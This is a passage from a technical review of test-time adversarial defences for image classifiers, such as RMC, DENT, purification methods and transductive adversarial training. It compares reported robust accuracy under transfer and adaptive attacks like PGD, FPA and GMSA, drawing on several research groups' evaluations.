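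Some other figures in the same paper should have raised doubts. A one-step attack reduced RMC's accuracy to 85.3%, slightly lower than many-step PGD did, although PGD is a much stronger attack. An attacker who had no access to the model, and crafted images on a separate, wider network with a multi-step attack, reduced it to 68.4%. The undefended network scored 67.2% on the same test, so RMC added about one point there, compared with 81 points against PGD. An attacker who knows less should not do better, so the better-informed attacker was probably aiming at a model that the defender no longer used.

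The results also depended on whether the developer had anticipated the attack. When Wu and colleagues left the attacker's method out of D′ but kept four others, accuracy under the one-step attack fell from 85.3% to 63.1%. Accuracy under PGD fell by less than two percentage points, but D′ still contained images made with a closely related attack.

### Attacks that stay one update behind

Let F₀ be the base model and Fₚ the model that RMC carries forward after p test images. A transfer attacker runs PGD against F₀. Wu and colleagues also devised PGD-skip, in which the attacker knows all p earlier inputs, uses them to compute Fₚ and runs PGD against that. In both cases, the defender then receives image p + 1, fine-tunes on its neighbours and predicts with the resulting model, which the attacker has not seen. Chen and colleagues class both attacks as non-adaptive because neither accounts for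 this last update, although PGD-skip accounts for the earlier ones.

PGD-skip still reduced RMC's accuracy to 14.9%, not far above the undefended network's 6.7%. One more update protected the model only a little, so most of the 87.5% accuracy must have come from the attacker attacking an outdated version of the model.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues measured the effect of cleansing alone. They let RMC adapt to earlier inputs, switched off fine-tuning for the next image, and then ran PGD. The test is fair because PGD attacked the same model that would classify the image. Accuracy was 11.7% after 100 inputs and 26.2% after 5,000, which suggests that cleansing has a real but modest effect that takes thousands of inputs to build up.

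Wu and colleagues tried one attack on the update, PGD-NN, in which the attacker knows D′ and alters the image so that its neighbours have the wrong labels. RMC kept 75.4% accuracy, while a simpler defence that projects the image onto its neighbours in D′ fell to 1.5%. But PGD-NN only changes which images RMC is fine-tuned on. The attacker never runs the fine-tuning to check whether the final prediction is wrong.

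They did not regard PGD-skip as a practical threat, because the attacker would have to see every input that reaches a public service and submit the altered image before anyone else sent another one. They therefore tested weaker versions, in which the attacker knows only some of the inputs or has to wait while others arrive, and extended the defence to resist them. The extended defence, RMC+, recomputes some of the altered images in D′ against the newly updated network after each prediction.

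In one setting, after 50 earlier inputs, RMC+ had 19.3% accuracy when the attacker could attack immediately, 51% when 50 other inputs came in between, and 63.7% when 100 did. When the attacker knew 70% of the inputs, RMC+ had 45.2% accuracy after 50 inputs and 68.5% after 150. None of these attackers simulated the coming update either.

### Re-running the update inside the attack

Chen and colleagues tested RMC, with its original settings for D′ and K, on sequences of 1,000 randomly chosen test images. For each image, the attacker simulated ten adaptations with FPA or GMSA. The attacker also kept a private copy of RMC and used its adapted model from one image as the starting point for the attack on the next. The defender ran RMC separately, with its own random choices, and the attacker never saw the resulting models. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, for attack budgets of 8/255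 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Data and base model | Base model alone, AutoAttack | RMC, transferred AutoAttack | RMC, transferred PGD | RMC, FPA | RMC, GMSA-AVG | RMC, GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 44.3 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 39.6 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.0 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
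| MNIST, adversarially trained | 87.7 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 58.8 |

With the standard CIFAR-10 network, RMC classified the transferred PGD images more accurately than clean ones (97.6% against 93.1%). This is probably because the altered images in D′ came from the same attack on the same base model, so fine-tuning taught the network to recognise that attack's traces.

FPA did about as well as GMSA in all four rows, so re-running the adaptation mattered far more against RMC than how the attacker combined the resulting models. This fits how RMC uses the test image, since two altered versions of a photograph that share most of their neighbours lead to similar fine-tuning. An image that fools the latest simulated model therefore has a good chance of fooling the next one.

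The adversarially trained models were less accurate under attack with RMC than without it. Accuracy fell from 44.3% to 39.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.7% to 58.8% on MNIST. If anything, the comparison favours RMC, because Chen and colleagues measured the base models with AutoAttack but used plain PGD to search for images against RMC. Their earlier preprint, *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, reports that under PGD the same base models kept 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on MNIST.

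RMC may be gradually undoing the network's adversarial training. Adversarial training needs fresh attacks against the current parameters, but the altered images in D′ were made before deployment, and calibration uses only clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.2% to 90.9% while robustness fell, which would be expected if the network were moving back towards ordinary training. On MNIST, however, clean accuracy fell too, from 99.6% to 97.0%, and Chen and colleagues did not test the cause.

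They repeated the GMSA experiments five times with different random seeds. These are the means and standard deviations, again in per cent:

| Data and base model | Base model alone, AutoAttack | RMC, GMSA-AVG | RMC, GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 8.50 ± 1.29 | 8.92 ± 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 43.58 ± 1.30 | 38.50 ± 2.07 | 39.00 ± 1.58 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.19 |
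| MNIST, adversarially trained | 87.86 ± 0.71 | 57.14 ± 5.83 | 59.48 ± 4.52 |

The loss of about five points on CIFAR-10 is small but probably real, since five runs with this spread determine each mean to within roughly a point. Results for the adversarially trained MNIST model vary much more. Drawing a different 1,000 images for each run would alone produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points at this accuracy, but the measured standard deviations are around three times as large. The carried state could explain the extra variation, because a bad update early in a sequence affects every later prediction.

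This evaluation needed 10,000 simulated adaptations for each attack on each base model. Wu and colleagues measured a delay of about one second per CIFAR-10 image on a V100 graphics card. At that speed, the simulated adaptations would take a little under three hours, or about 28 hours for the full test set of 10,000 images. On ImageNet, they measured 20 to 40 seconds per image, so the same test with 1,000 images would take between two and five days, not counting the search for altered images. The evaluator also has to attack the images in order, because each attack must use the model as it was after the previous image.

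Here too, the training takes more computation than the search. A GMSA-AVG search with 40 PGD steps takes 55 · 40 = 2,200 gradient passes per image. Fine-tuning uses about 819 of the 1,024 neighbours, so ten adaptations take about 8,190 passes even at one epoch each, not counting calibration.

Croce and colleagues did not include RMC among the nine defences they re-tested, but describe this evaluation as a complementary analysis. The exact figures therefore come from only one group's experiments, although the 14.9% that Wu and colleagues measured with PGD-skip supports the same general conclusion.

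### When the attacker can see the current model

In the evaluation above, the attacker had to work from its own copy of RMC. Chen and colleagues call the defender's states "leaked" if the attacker can also see the stored data and updated models from earlier rounds. The attacker cannot reproduce these exactly by simulation because the defender's randomness is private.

PGD-skip assumes leaked states, and the preprint by Chen and colleagues compares it with FPA and GMSA on those terms. They first crafted 100 altered images against the base model and let the defence adapt to them. The attacker then received the adapted model and altered one new test image. They repeated this last step 1,000 times with different test images, reusing the same first 100 to save computation. Robust accuracy is again in per cent:

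| Data and base model | Defence | PGD-skip | FPA | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | RMC | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | RMC+ | 75.1 | 60.7 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | RMC | 34.8 | 33.1 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | RMC+ | 81.5 | 71.7 | 37.3 | 23.5 |
| MNIST, standard | RMC | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
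| MNIST, standard | RMC+ | 89.6 | 80.7 | 27.1 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | RMC | 6.4 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | RMC+ | 85.5 | 69.8 | 9.6 | 4.0 |

Plain RMC loses most of its remaining robustness. With the adversarially trained base models, its accuracy under GMSA-MIN is 16.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on MNIST, compared with 39.6% and 58.8% when the states stayed hidden. The leak doesn't account for all of the difference, because the hidden-state test averaged accuracy over a whole sequence, while this one always attacked the image after the hundredth.

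With the standard CIFAR-10 network, RMC+ kept 75.1% accuracy against PGD-skip, which attacks the exact current model, but only 4.8% against GMSA-MIN, which also simulates the next update. An evaluator who gave the attacker full access to the defender's state but ran only PGD-skip would therefore have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 70 points. FPA would not have revealed the weakness either, since it left accuracy at 60.7%. Recomputing the stored images probably makes successive models differ more than they do in plain RMC, so the attacker has to find an image that fools several of them at once.

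It is less clear how much a deployed system could rely on hidden states. Wu and colleagues are right that an attacker on a busy public service would rarely know every input. Their objection also partly applies to the hidden-state evaluation, because the attacker there supplied all 1,000 images and no other user interfered. Chen and colleagues left out the delayed and partial versions of PGD-skip on the grounds that they restrict a fully informed attacker, so they did not measure how GMSA performs when the attacker knows only part of the traffic. But the defender does not control this kind of secrecy, which depends on how many other people use the service and is weakest when the service is quiet or when most queries come from the attacker.

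Because the model carries its state forward, an attacker could plan a whole sequence of altered images, giving up mistakes on some early ones to steer the model towards a state in which later ones are easier to get wrong. Wu and colleagues ask in their conclusion whether such planning could do more damage, but neither group explored it. In the evaluation by Chen and colleagues, the attacker chose each image only to cause a mistake on that image, so even the figures for hidden states are upper bounds on robustness.

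## Defences that make small updates at test time

RMC fine-tunes a network on hundreds of labelled images for each prediction and keeps the changes for the next one. DENT (defensive entropy minimisation) changes much less. Its best version takes six gradient steps on a small part of the network's parameters, predicts, and restores the original network before the next batch. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, reported that DENT raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of adversarially trained models under AutoAttack by more than 20 percentage points. Re-running such a short update inside an attack takes little compute. Against DENT, however, doing so made the attack almost no stronger, because a well-chosen attack on the original network was already enough.

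### How DENT updates the network

DENT grew out of tent, a method that keeps a classifier accurate when test images differ from the training images in ordinary ways, such as fog or blur. The defender has no labels for the test images, so both methods minimise the entropy of the network's predictions instead:

H(p) = − Σ_c p_c · log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly across classes. A prediction of 55% dog and 45% cat has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.06 for 99% dog and 1% cat. An attacker moves an image across the boundary between two classes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that lowering the entropy would interfere with this because it moves predictions away from boundaries.

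DENT adjusts only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. For a value z in one channel, such a layer computes

γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned in training. The first version of DENT uses the same γ and β for all 128 images in a batch and takes 30 steps. The six-step version, which Wang and colleagues call dent+, gives every image its own γ and β. It also minimises a slightly different quantity:

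(average of H(pᵢ) over the images) − H(average of pᵢ over the images)

The first term makes each prediction more confident. The second rewards predictions spread evenly over the classes, so the network can't reduce its entropy by giving every image the same label. An ordinary CIFAR-10 batch of 128 images has about 13 from each class, so an even spread is a good assumption.

The first term lowers the entropy, which strengthens whichever class the network already favours. If an attacker has made the network 99% confident that a dog is an airplane, this term makes it even more confident. An image just on the wrong side of a boundary is more likely to be classified correctly again, because the update moves the boundary a little and the second term may pull the image towards another class.

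### Confident attacks remove the gain

Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack through the whole defence, so that DENT updated the network each time the attack changed the images. For a base model trained with extra unlabelled photographs, DENT raised accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 82.3%. They explained that the attacker's gradient is always "stale" because DENT updates again after every step of the attack. They denied that this was gradient obfuscation, since DENT seemed to have none of the causes that Athalye and colleagues had described. But a stale gradient, whatever its cause, can still make an attack miss adversarial examples that exist.

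They also tried attacks designed for DENT. In one, they ran AutoAttack on the base model and submitted the finished images to a batch-wise version of the defence. Neither this attack nor running AutoAttack through the defence was reliably stronger. With an adversarially trained network, accuracy was 50.0% on the transferred images and 50.4% when AutoAttack ran through the defence, compared with 42.0% for the network alone. With a network without adversarial training and a budget of only 1.5/255, accuracy was 82.5% on the transferred images and 21.2% when the attack ran through the defence.

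Chen and colleagues tested the six-step version of DENT on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. AutoAttack only needs the network to get an image wrong, but they looked for images that the base model gets wrong with high confidence, which six small steps are less likely to correct. They ran PGD 14 times on each image, five times from different random starts and nine times towards a particular wrong class, and kept the result with the highest probability for a wrong class. They did not simulate DENT's updates.

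The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255 for seven publicly available base models. The last column shows the lowest accuracy under FPA and the two variants of GMSA.

| Training of the base model | Base model alone, AutoAttack | DENT, AutoAttack run through it | DENT, transferred AutoAttack | DENT, confident PGD on the base | DENT, FPA or GMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 58.0 | 78.8 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 |
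| Extra unlabelled data | 57.3 | 80.1 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Pruning | 54.9 | 76.5 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Emphasis on misclassified images | 53.6 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Pre-training | 51.8 | 77.2 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Fast adversarial training | 42.4 | 69.7 | 48.9 | 44.1 | 44.3 |
| Margin maximisation | 39.7 | 62.8 | 44.8 | 39.9 | 39.1 |

With the first model, the apparent gain from DENT falls from 20.8 points to 1.3. The attack that ran through the defence had the most information but did worst in every row, so it evidently missed adversarial examples.

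FPA and GMSA added two more rounds, in which the attacker also targeted the updated networks. These rounds lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points, or eight images in 1,000. In one row, accuracy was slightly higher than under PGD alone, presumably by chance. DENT probably changes the network so little that images that fool the base model with high confidence still fool the updated one.

Almost all of the compute in this evaluation went into the search for adversarial images. Three simulated updates of six steps each take about 18 gradient passes per image, compared with 8,400 for the GMSA-AVG search with these settings. Spending more compute on simulating updates would not have made up for keeping AutoAttack's objective.

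DENT's remaining advantage over the base models is between −0.6 and 2.4 points. Even this may overstate its benefit, because Chen and colleagues tested the base models with the full AutoAttack and DENT with PGD-based attacks. DENT also slows the classifier down. Wang and colleagues measured 3.6 times the usual computation for one update step and about 26 times for ten, so six steps should take roughly 16 times as much.

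### Sorting the images by class

An attacker can also exploit DENT's assumption that a batch contains a mixture of classes. Chen and colleagues let the attacker collect up to 256 images, alter them as before, sort them by their true labels and send them in that order. With batches of 128, each batch holds only about half of the ten classes.

All seven models were 2.5 to 7.7 points less robust with DENT than without it. With DENT, accuracy for the first model in the table fell from 59.3% to 50.3%, while the base model alone scored 58.0%. Sorting does not affect a fixed model, because it classifies each image separately.

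Sorting probably works because of the term that rewards an even spread of predictions, though Chen and colleagues don't explain the effect. In the version they describe, only γ and β change and each image has its own values for them, so this term is the only link between one image's update and the others. In a sorted batch, it pushes predictions towards classes that hardly occur in that batch.

The standard test would not have revealed the problem. When Chen and colleagues sorted images transferred from AutoAttack, the first model scored 58.0% with or without DENT. Sorted batches may also arise without an attacker. Wang and colleagues suggest consecutive video frames as one natural source of small batches, and such frames mostly show the same objects.

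### Nine defences that optimise during inference

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an iterative computation on each input before predicting. Seven alter the image to remove the attacker's changes (purification), and two alter the computation inside the network. Most do not retrain the classifier's weights on the test inputs, so they are not strictly transductive, but they pose a similar difficulty for the attacker because part of the defence's computation happens after the attack and depends on it.

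The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent and inference time relative to the base model. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255.

| Defence | Inference time | Accuracy before re-testing | Accuracy re-measured | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Closed-loop control of activations | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
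| HD, which raises the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Online purification | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+, purification with a discriminator | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive reversal | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Score-based purification | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The figures before re-testing come from the original papers, except the one for closed-loop control, which Croce and colleagues measured when they reproduced the defence. They tested contrastive reversal with batches of 50 instead of 512 so that it would fit on one graphics card, and they acknowledge that the smaller batches may have weakened the defence.

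Five of the nine defences used a base model that was already robust. None of the five made it more robust, and four made it less robust. The other four defences improved weak base models, but only score-based purification improved one by much. Its original evaluation approximated the gradient with BPDA, although an exact gradient was available. Croce and colleagues used the exact gradient and averaged it over 200 random draws with EoT, which lowered accuracy under attack from 69.7% to 33.7%. Unless a stronger attack is found, the defence therefore raises that accuracy from zero to about a third. Ordinary adversarial training still does better, and it doesn't multiply inference time by 176.

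The anti-adversary defence can make an attack fail without making any prediction more robust. At test time, it changes the image in two gradient steps to make the network more confident in the label it already predicts. This should not change the label, apart from rare numerical errors, so the defence makes the same mistakes as the base model. But the loss becomes almost flat around each image, so PGD has no useful gradient and Square Attack has no useful scores. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, which needs only the predicted label. Accuracy under this attack was 66.6% both with and without the defence. DENT's entropy term also increases confidence in existing predictions, which may partly explain why AutoAttack did so badly when run through DENT.

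### An adaptive attack that was supposed to be infeasible

Closed-loop control assumes that an attacker's changes push a network's activations away from the patterns that clean images produce. Before deployment, the developer compresses the activations of clean images at each layer, for example with principal component analysis. At test time, the defender adds an offset uᵢ to the output of layer i and runs several gradient steps to find offsets that bring the activations closer to their compressed versions. The network then predicts with these offsets in place.

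Its designers evaluated it by attacking the base model and transferring the resulting images to the defended model. They considered adaptive attacks infeasible because the attacker would have to steer all the offsets to zero, and because calculating gradients through the optimisation would be too difficult. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments, because the network can also be wrong when the offsets are not zero, and an attacker can use an approximate gradient.

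No trained models were available, so they trained their own and searched for settings that roughly matched the published results. Their version had 89.1% clean accuracy and 34.5% under a transferred 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 2/255, while the designers had reported 50%. The adaptive attack then repeats three operations:

1. Run the defence on the current image to find its offsets.
2. Hold the offsets constant and calculate the gradient of the final prediction with respect to the pixels.
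3. Change the image along that gradient, and start again.

This leaves out how the pixels affect the offsets, much as FPA leaves out how the attack images affect the defender's training. Still, with the same 20 steps as before, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, and 100 steps of APGD, one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting versions of PGD, reduced it to 5.6%.

The attack does not need much compute. One prediction takes five forward and four backward passes through the network, and the attacker needs one more backward pass to get the gradient for the pixels. A hundred steps therefore take about 500 forward and 500 backward passes per image, five times as many as the same attack on the base model. Measured inference time is 59 times the base model's, probably because other parts of the implementation are slow, but an attacker could tolerate that delay too.

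### Online purification and its cost

Online purification relies on a second task that needs no labels. In the version that Croce and colleagues tested, the developer trains the classifier to give similar outputs for two randomly altered copies of the same image, for instance a crop and a mirror image. At test time, the defender changes the incoming image to make the two outputs agree as closely as possible. The defender tries eleven limits on the size of the change, with five gradient steps for each, and keeps the image whose outputs agree best.

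The original paper reported 51.0% accuracy under a one-step attack transferred from the base model. In its experiments, as in the original RMC experiments, the one-step attack often lowered accuracy more than PGD did, which is a warning sign of a faulty evaluation.

Croce and colleagues attacked the full procedure by averaging BPDA gradients over the intermediate images and the final purified image, rather than using only the final one, to push all of these images towards a wrong classification. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 3.7%.

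This attack takes much more compute than the previous one. Each purification takes 110 forward and backward passes, so 1,000 steps take at least 110,000 gradient passes per image, or 110 million for 1,000 images. GMSA-AVG needs about the same number to attack a defence with ten full training runs on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A defence that makes only a small update can therefore still take a lot of compute to evaluate. Full retraining is slow, but the attacker repeats it only once per round, whereas purification inside PGD must run at every step for every image.

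### Why transferred AutoAttack images give inflated results

By default, AutoAttack returns some photographs unchanged. This is harmless when an evaluator tests the same fixed model, because only the number of successes matters. It distorts the result when the evaluator passes the images on to another model, and it inflated the transfer result for SODEF.

The first base model in the DENT table shows how large the effect could be. It classifies 857 of 1,000 clean images correctly and 580 under AutoAttack. The attack therefore succeeds on 277 images and returns the other 723 unchanged, including 143 that the model misclassifies even without an attack. If Chen and colleagues used the default output for their transfer test, DENT received only 277 altered images in a test meant to attack all 1,000.

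Two errors then raise the score. First, some of the 580 images that withstood the attack have altered versions that bring the base model close to a mistake. A small update could make the model misclassify these versions, but the defence is never tested on them. Second, the 277 images on which the attack succeeded may be only just on the wrong side of a boundary, because AutoAttack does not keep raising the model's confidence in the wrong answer. A small update may correct some of them. Even a defence that moved the boundary at random could therefore appear to help, because it would correct some images and lose hardly any.

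Croce and colleagues measured the difference for several defences. HD on a strong base model scored 69.2% against AutoAttack's default output and 65.9% when they transferred the images with the highest loss, whether or not these had fooled the base model. Contrastive reversal scored 67.0% and 63.9% respectively. The designers of both defences had noticed that PGD did more damage than AutoAttack, which is strange because AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD.

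A transfer attack is not adapted to the defence, so it can make a harmful defence look useful. AID-purifier alters the image until a second network no longer classifies it as an attack. Its base model alone scored 49.3%. With AID-purifier added, the score was 56.0% against transferred images, a gain of almost seven points, but 43.8% when Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence, a loss of 5.5 points.

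### Inputs that change the predictions on other inputs

Updating a model on a batch also creates a weakness that a fixed model does not have. An attacker who submits some of the images in the batch can change the predictions on other people's images without altering those images. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this for six methods designed for fog, blur and similar corruptions, including tent, from which DENT took its objective.

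Most of these methods recalculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ in the batch normalisation layers from the current batch. Suppose four images have the values 1, 2, 3 and 2 in some channel. The mean is 2, and the third image is above it. If an attacker replaces the fourth image with one whose value is 10, the mean rises to 4 and the third image is now below it, although it has not changed. In a deep network, this happens in many layers. If the method also updates γ and β, the attacker can influence the other images through the gradient steps as well.

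Wu, Jia and colleagues used batches of 200 images and tried to make the network give a particular wrong label to one image that the attacker had not altered. The test sets are standard collections of corrupted photographs. The ranges below cover all six methods.

| Test set | Malicious images in the batch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 83–93% |
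| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 72–94% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 93–99% |

An attacker can also target all the other images in the batch at once. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images with unrestricted pixel values raised Tent's error rate on the untouched images from 45% to 75%. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attacker needed 32 malicious images for a success rate near 100% against a single ImageNet-C image.

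The attack is another bilevel problem, but Wu, Jia and colleagues mostly avoided the inner optimisation by ignoring the gradient steps on γ and β. They accounted only for how the malicious images change μ and σ. This worked about as well as attacking the full update, and the attacker did not need to know which of the six methods the defender used. As with DENT, the update was small enough that the attacker did not have to simulate all of it.

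The attacker knew the current model and could see every other image in the batch, which is unrealistic for most public services. Defences helped only partly. Adversarially training the base model made eight malicious images on ImageNet-C far less effective, but 32 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The defender can also mix the batch's statistics with those from training. With a robust base model, giving the training statistics 60% of the weight reduced the success rate of 20 malicious images to about 20%, without losing much accuracy on corrupted images. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid the problem altogether, though they usually cope less well with corruption.

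Robust accuracy does not measure this kind of harm, because it counts mistakes only on the images that the attacker altered. Wang and colleagues tested DENT on batches that mixed altered and clean images, but they reported accuracy only for the altered ones, so their results don't show how accurate DENT was on the clean ones.

Later attacks need less information. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) lists three from 2024 and 2025 that work without access to other users' images. These attacks affect all inputs or whole classes, so an operator might notice that one label has suddenly become common. Nguyen and Nguyen studied a more selective attacker, who wants errors only on images that carry a chosen visual pattern. This attacker knows the original model, perhaps because it is public, but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images.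 The attacker's own images must still be in the same batch as the victim's.

Across five adaptation methods and two kinds of pattern, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of the marked images on CIFAR-10-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. The distribution of predicted labels stayed close to normal. Two of the five methods discard images with high entropy before adapting, but this did not stop the attack, because the malicious images had lower entropy than ordinary ones. Replacing the batch mean with a median still left a success rate of about 80%. Averaging the model's weights over time cut the success rate to about 13%, but it rose to about 41% after Nguyen and Nguyen made a simple change to the malicious images.

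## Defences that retrain from scratch on every test batch

RMC and DENT start from a finished network and adjust it. A defender can instead train a new network from scratch for every batch of test images, so the model that makes the predictions doesn't exist when the attacker acts. Chen and colleagues tested three defences of this kind. DANN, which they borrowed from research on domain adaptation, looked robust until they attacked several retrained networks at once. ATRM and TADV, which they designed themselves, add adversarial training. Both kept about 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 41% to 45% for a single adversarially trained network.

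### DANN: making test images look like training images

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is meant for a developer who has labels for one kind of data but needs predictions on another, for instance labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches. Chen and colleagues treated the clean training set D as the labelled kind and the attacked test batch U′ as the unlabelled kind. The network has three parts. An encoder φ turns an image into features, a predictor c turns the features into a label, and a discriminator uses the same features to guess whether the image came from D or from U′. Training looks for features that help the predictor but not the discriminator:

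min over φ and c of [ average loss of c(φ(x)) on D + α · d(φ(D), φ(U′)) ]

The discriminator estimates the distance d, which is large when the two sets of features are easy to tell apart. The weight α starts at 0 and rises during training.

DANN never trains on an attacked image with a correct label, so any protection must come from the matching. If the attacker's changes leave a common trace in the test images, the discriminator can use it to recognise those images, and the encoder has to discard it. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, for 100 epochs on each attacked batch.

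The table gives accuracy in per cent at the usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The last row comes from Chen and colleagues' earlier preprint, which has no AutoAttack figure.

| Data | Clean images | Transferred AutoAttack | Transferred PGD | FPA | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.6 | 66.6 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
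| CIFAR-10, preprint | 92.1 | – | 54.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network to 39.5% on CIFAR-10 and 88.9% on MNIST. Although FPA re-runs the defender's whole training ten times, it made DANN look 14 points more robust than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 8 points more robust on MNIST. Both leads almost disappeared when DANN was attacked with GMSA.

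### Why attacking the latest network failed

DANN probably learns to ignore whatever trace the latest attack left, so FPA keeps targeting weaknesses that the next round of training removes, as happened with versions A and B in the earlier example. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that GMSA-MIN's batches became stronger from round to round.

GMSA images have to fool the networks from all the earlier rounds, and each of those networks has learned to ignore a different trace, so the images that succeed must exploit something the networks have in common. One plausible explanation is a gap in the matching, though Chen and colleagues did not examine the cause. The discriminator compares whole sets of images and has no test labels, so it can't check whether the dogs in the batch ended up near the dogs in the training set. If the attacker gives dogs the features of cats and cats the features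 of dogs, the batch as a whole looks just like the training set and the distance is close to zero, but the predictor gets every swapped image wrong.

The two CIFAR-10 rows show how much an FPA result can depend on a detail of the defence. FPA left 54.0% accuracy in one paper and 8.6% in the other, although the network type, number of epochs and attack settings were the same. The stated difference is the final value of α, which is 1 in the later paper and 0.1 in the preprint. However, α rises to 1 in the preprint's formula, which contradicts its text. If the text is right, stronger matching lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points and defeated FPA, but did little against GMSA.

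### ATRM: matching combined with adversarial training

ATRM, short for adversarial training via representation matching, appears only in the preprint. It keeps DANN's matching but replaces the clean training images with attacked ones:

min over φ and c of [ average loss of c(φ(x′)) on D′ + α · d(φ(D′), φ(U′)) ]

D′ is the training set after PGD has changed each image to raise the loss. The predictor now learns from attacked images with correct labels, and the matching compares attacked images with attacked images. Chen and colleagues measured 53.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of their attacks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary adversarial training under PGD. On MNIST, the figures were 94.3% and 91.6%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about one point, to 85.1%. They warn that the method needs a lot of computation, since every batch requires its own run of adversarial training.

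A gain of 12 points is large for this field, but the comparison doesn't show what causes it. ATRM differs from the baseline because it uses the test batch and because it trains a network that the attacker has never seen. Separating the two effects would require retraining without the matching term, an experiment the preprint doesn't include.

ATRM's results suggest that matching to the test batch matters little. ATRM kept 60.7% accuracy on PGD images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network, and 61.6% on FPA images, which came from networks that the attacker had trained with ATRM on earlier attacked batches. If the matching changed the network much, simulating it should have helped the attacker.

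### TADV: retraining without the test batch

The later paper by Chen and colleagues drops ATRM and introduces a simpler defence, transductive adversarial training (TADV). When a batch arrives, the defender repeats ordinary adversarial training from scratch with fresh private randomness and predicts with the new network. In the procedure they describe, the arrival of the batch only triggers the training, although the paper's introduction refers to retraining "on a new batch of test-time data". The attacker trains ten networks with independent randomness and crafts images against all of them. The defender then trains another network and tests whether the images fool it too.

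The table sets TADV beside ATRM. The baseline is a single network with ordinary adversarial training, attacked directly.

| Data and defence | Clean images | Baseline, and the attack on it | Transferred PGD | FPA | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ATRM | 85.1 | 41.1 (PGD) | 60.7 | 61.6 | 53.5 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TADV | 88.5 | 45.3 (AutoAttack) | 59.1 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
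| MNIST, ATRM | 99.0 | 91.6 (PGD) | 95.6 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 95.2 |
| MNIST, TADV | 99.1 | 86.6 (AutoAttack) | 96.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.5 |

TADV does almost exactly as well as ATRM, although it uses nothing from the test batch. This suggests that the protection comes from the fresh network rather than from ATRM's matching. The comparison is loose, because TADV used a much smaller network (ResNet-20), ten PGD steps in training instead of five, and batches that were half clean.

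Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, made a more direct comparison by retraining adversarially on every batch, with and without an extra loss on the test images. This loss penalises the network for labelling a test image and a slightly altered copy of it differently. Under ten rounds of GMSA, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.6% both with and without the extra loss. On MNIST, the extra loss lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 90.0%. When they also let the network decline to answer, which changes what counts as an error, the extra loss raised the CIFAR-10 score from 72.5% to 73.9%. A theorem in the 2021 preprint shows that test inputs can help in principle, but they were of little practical use in these experiments.

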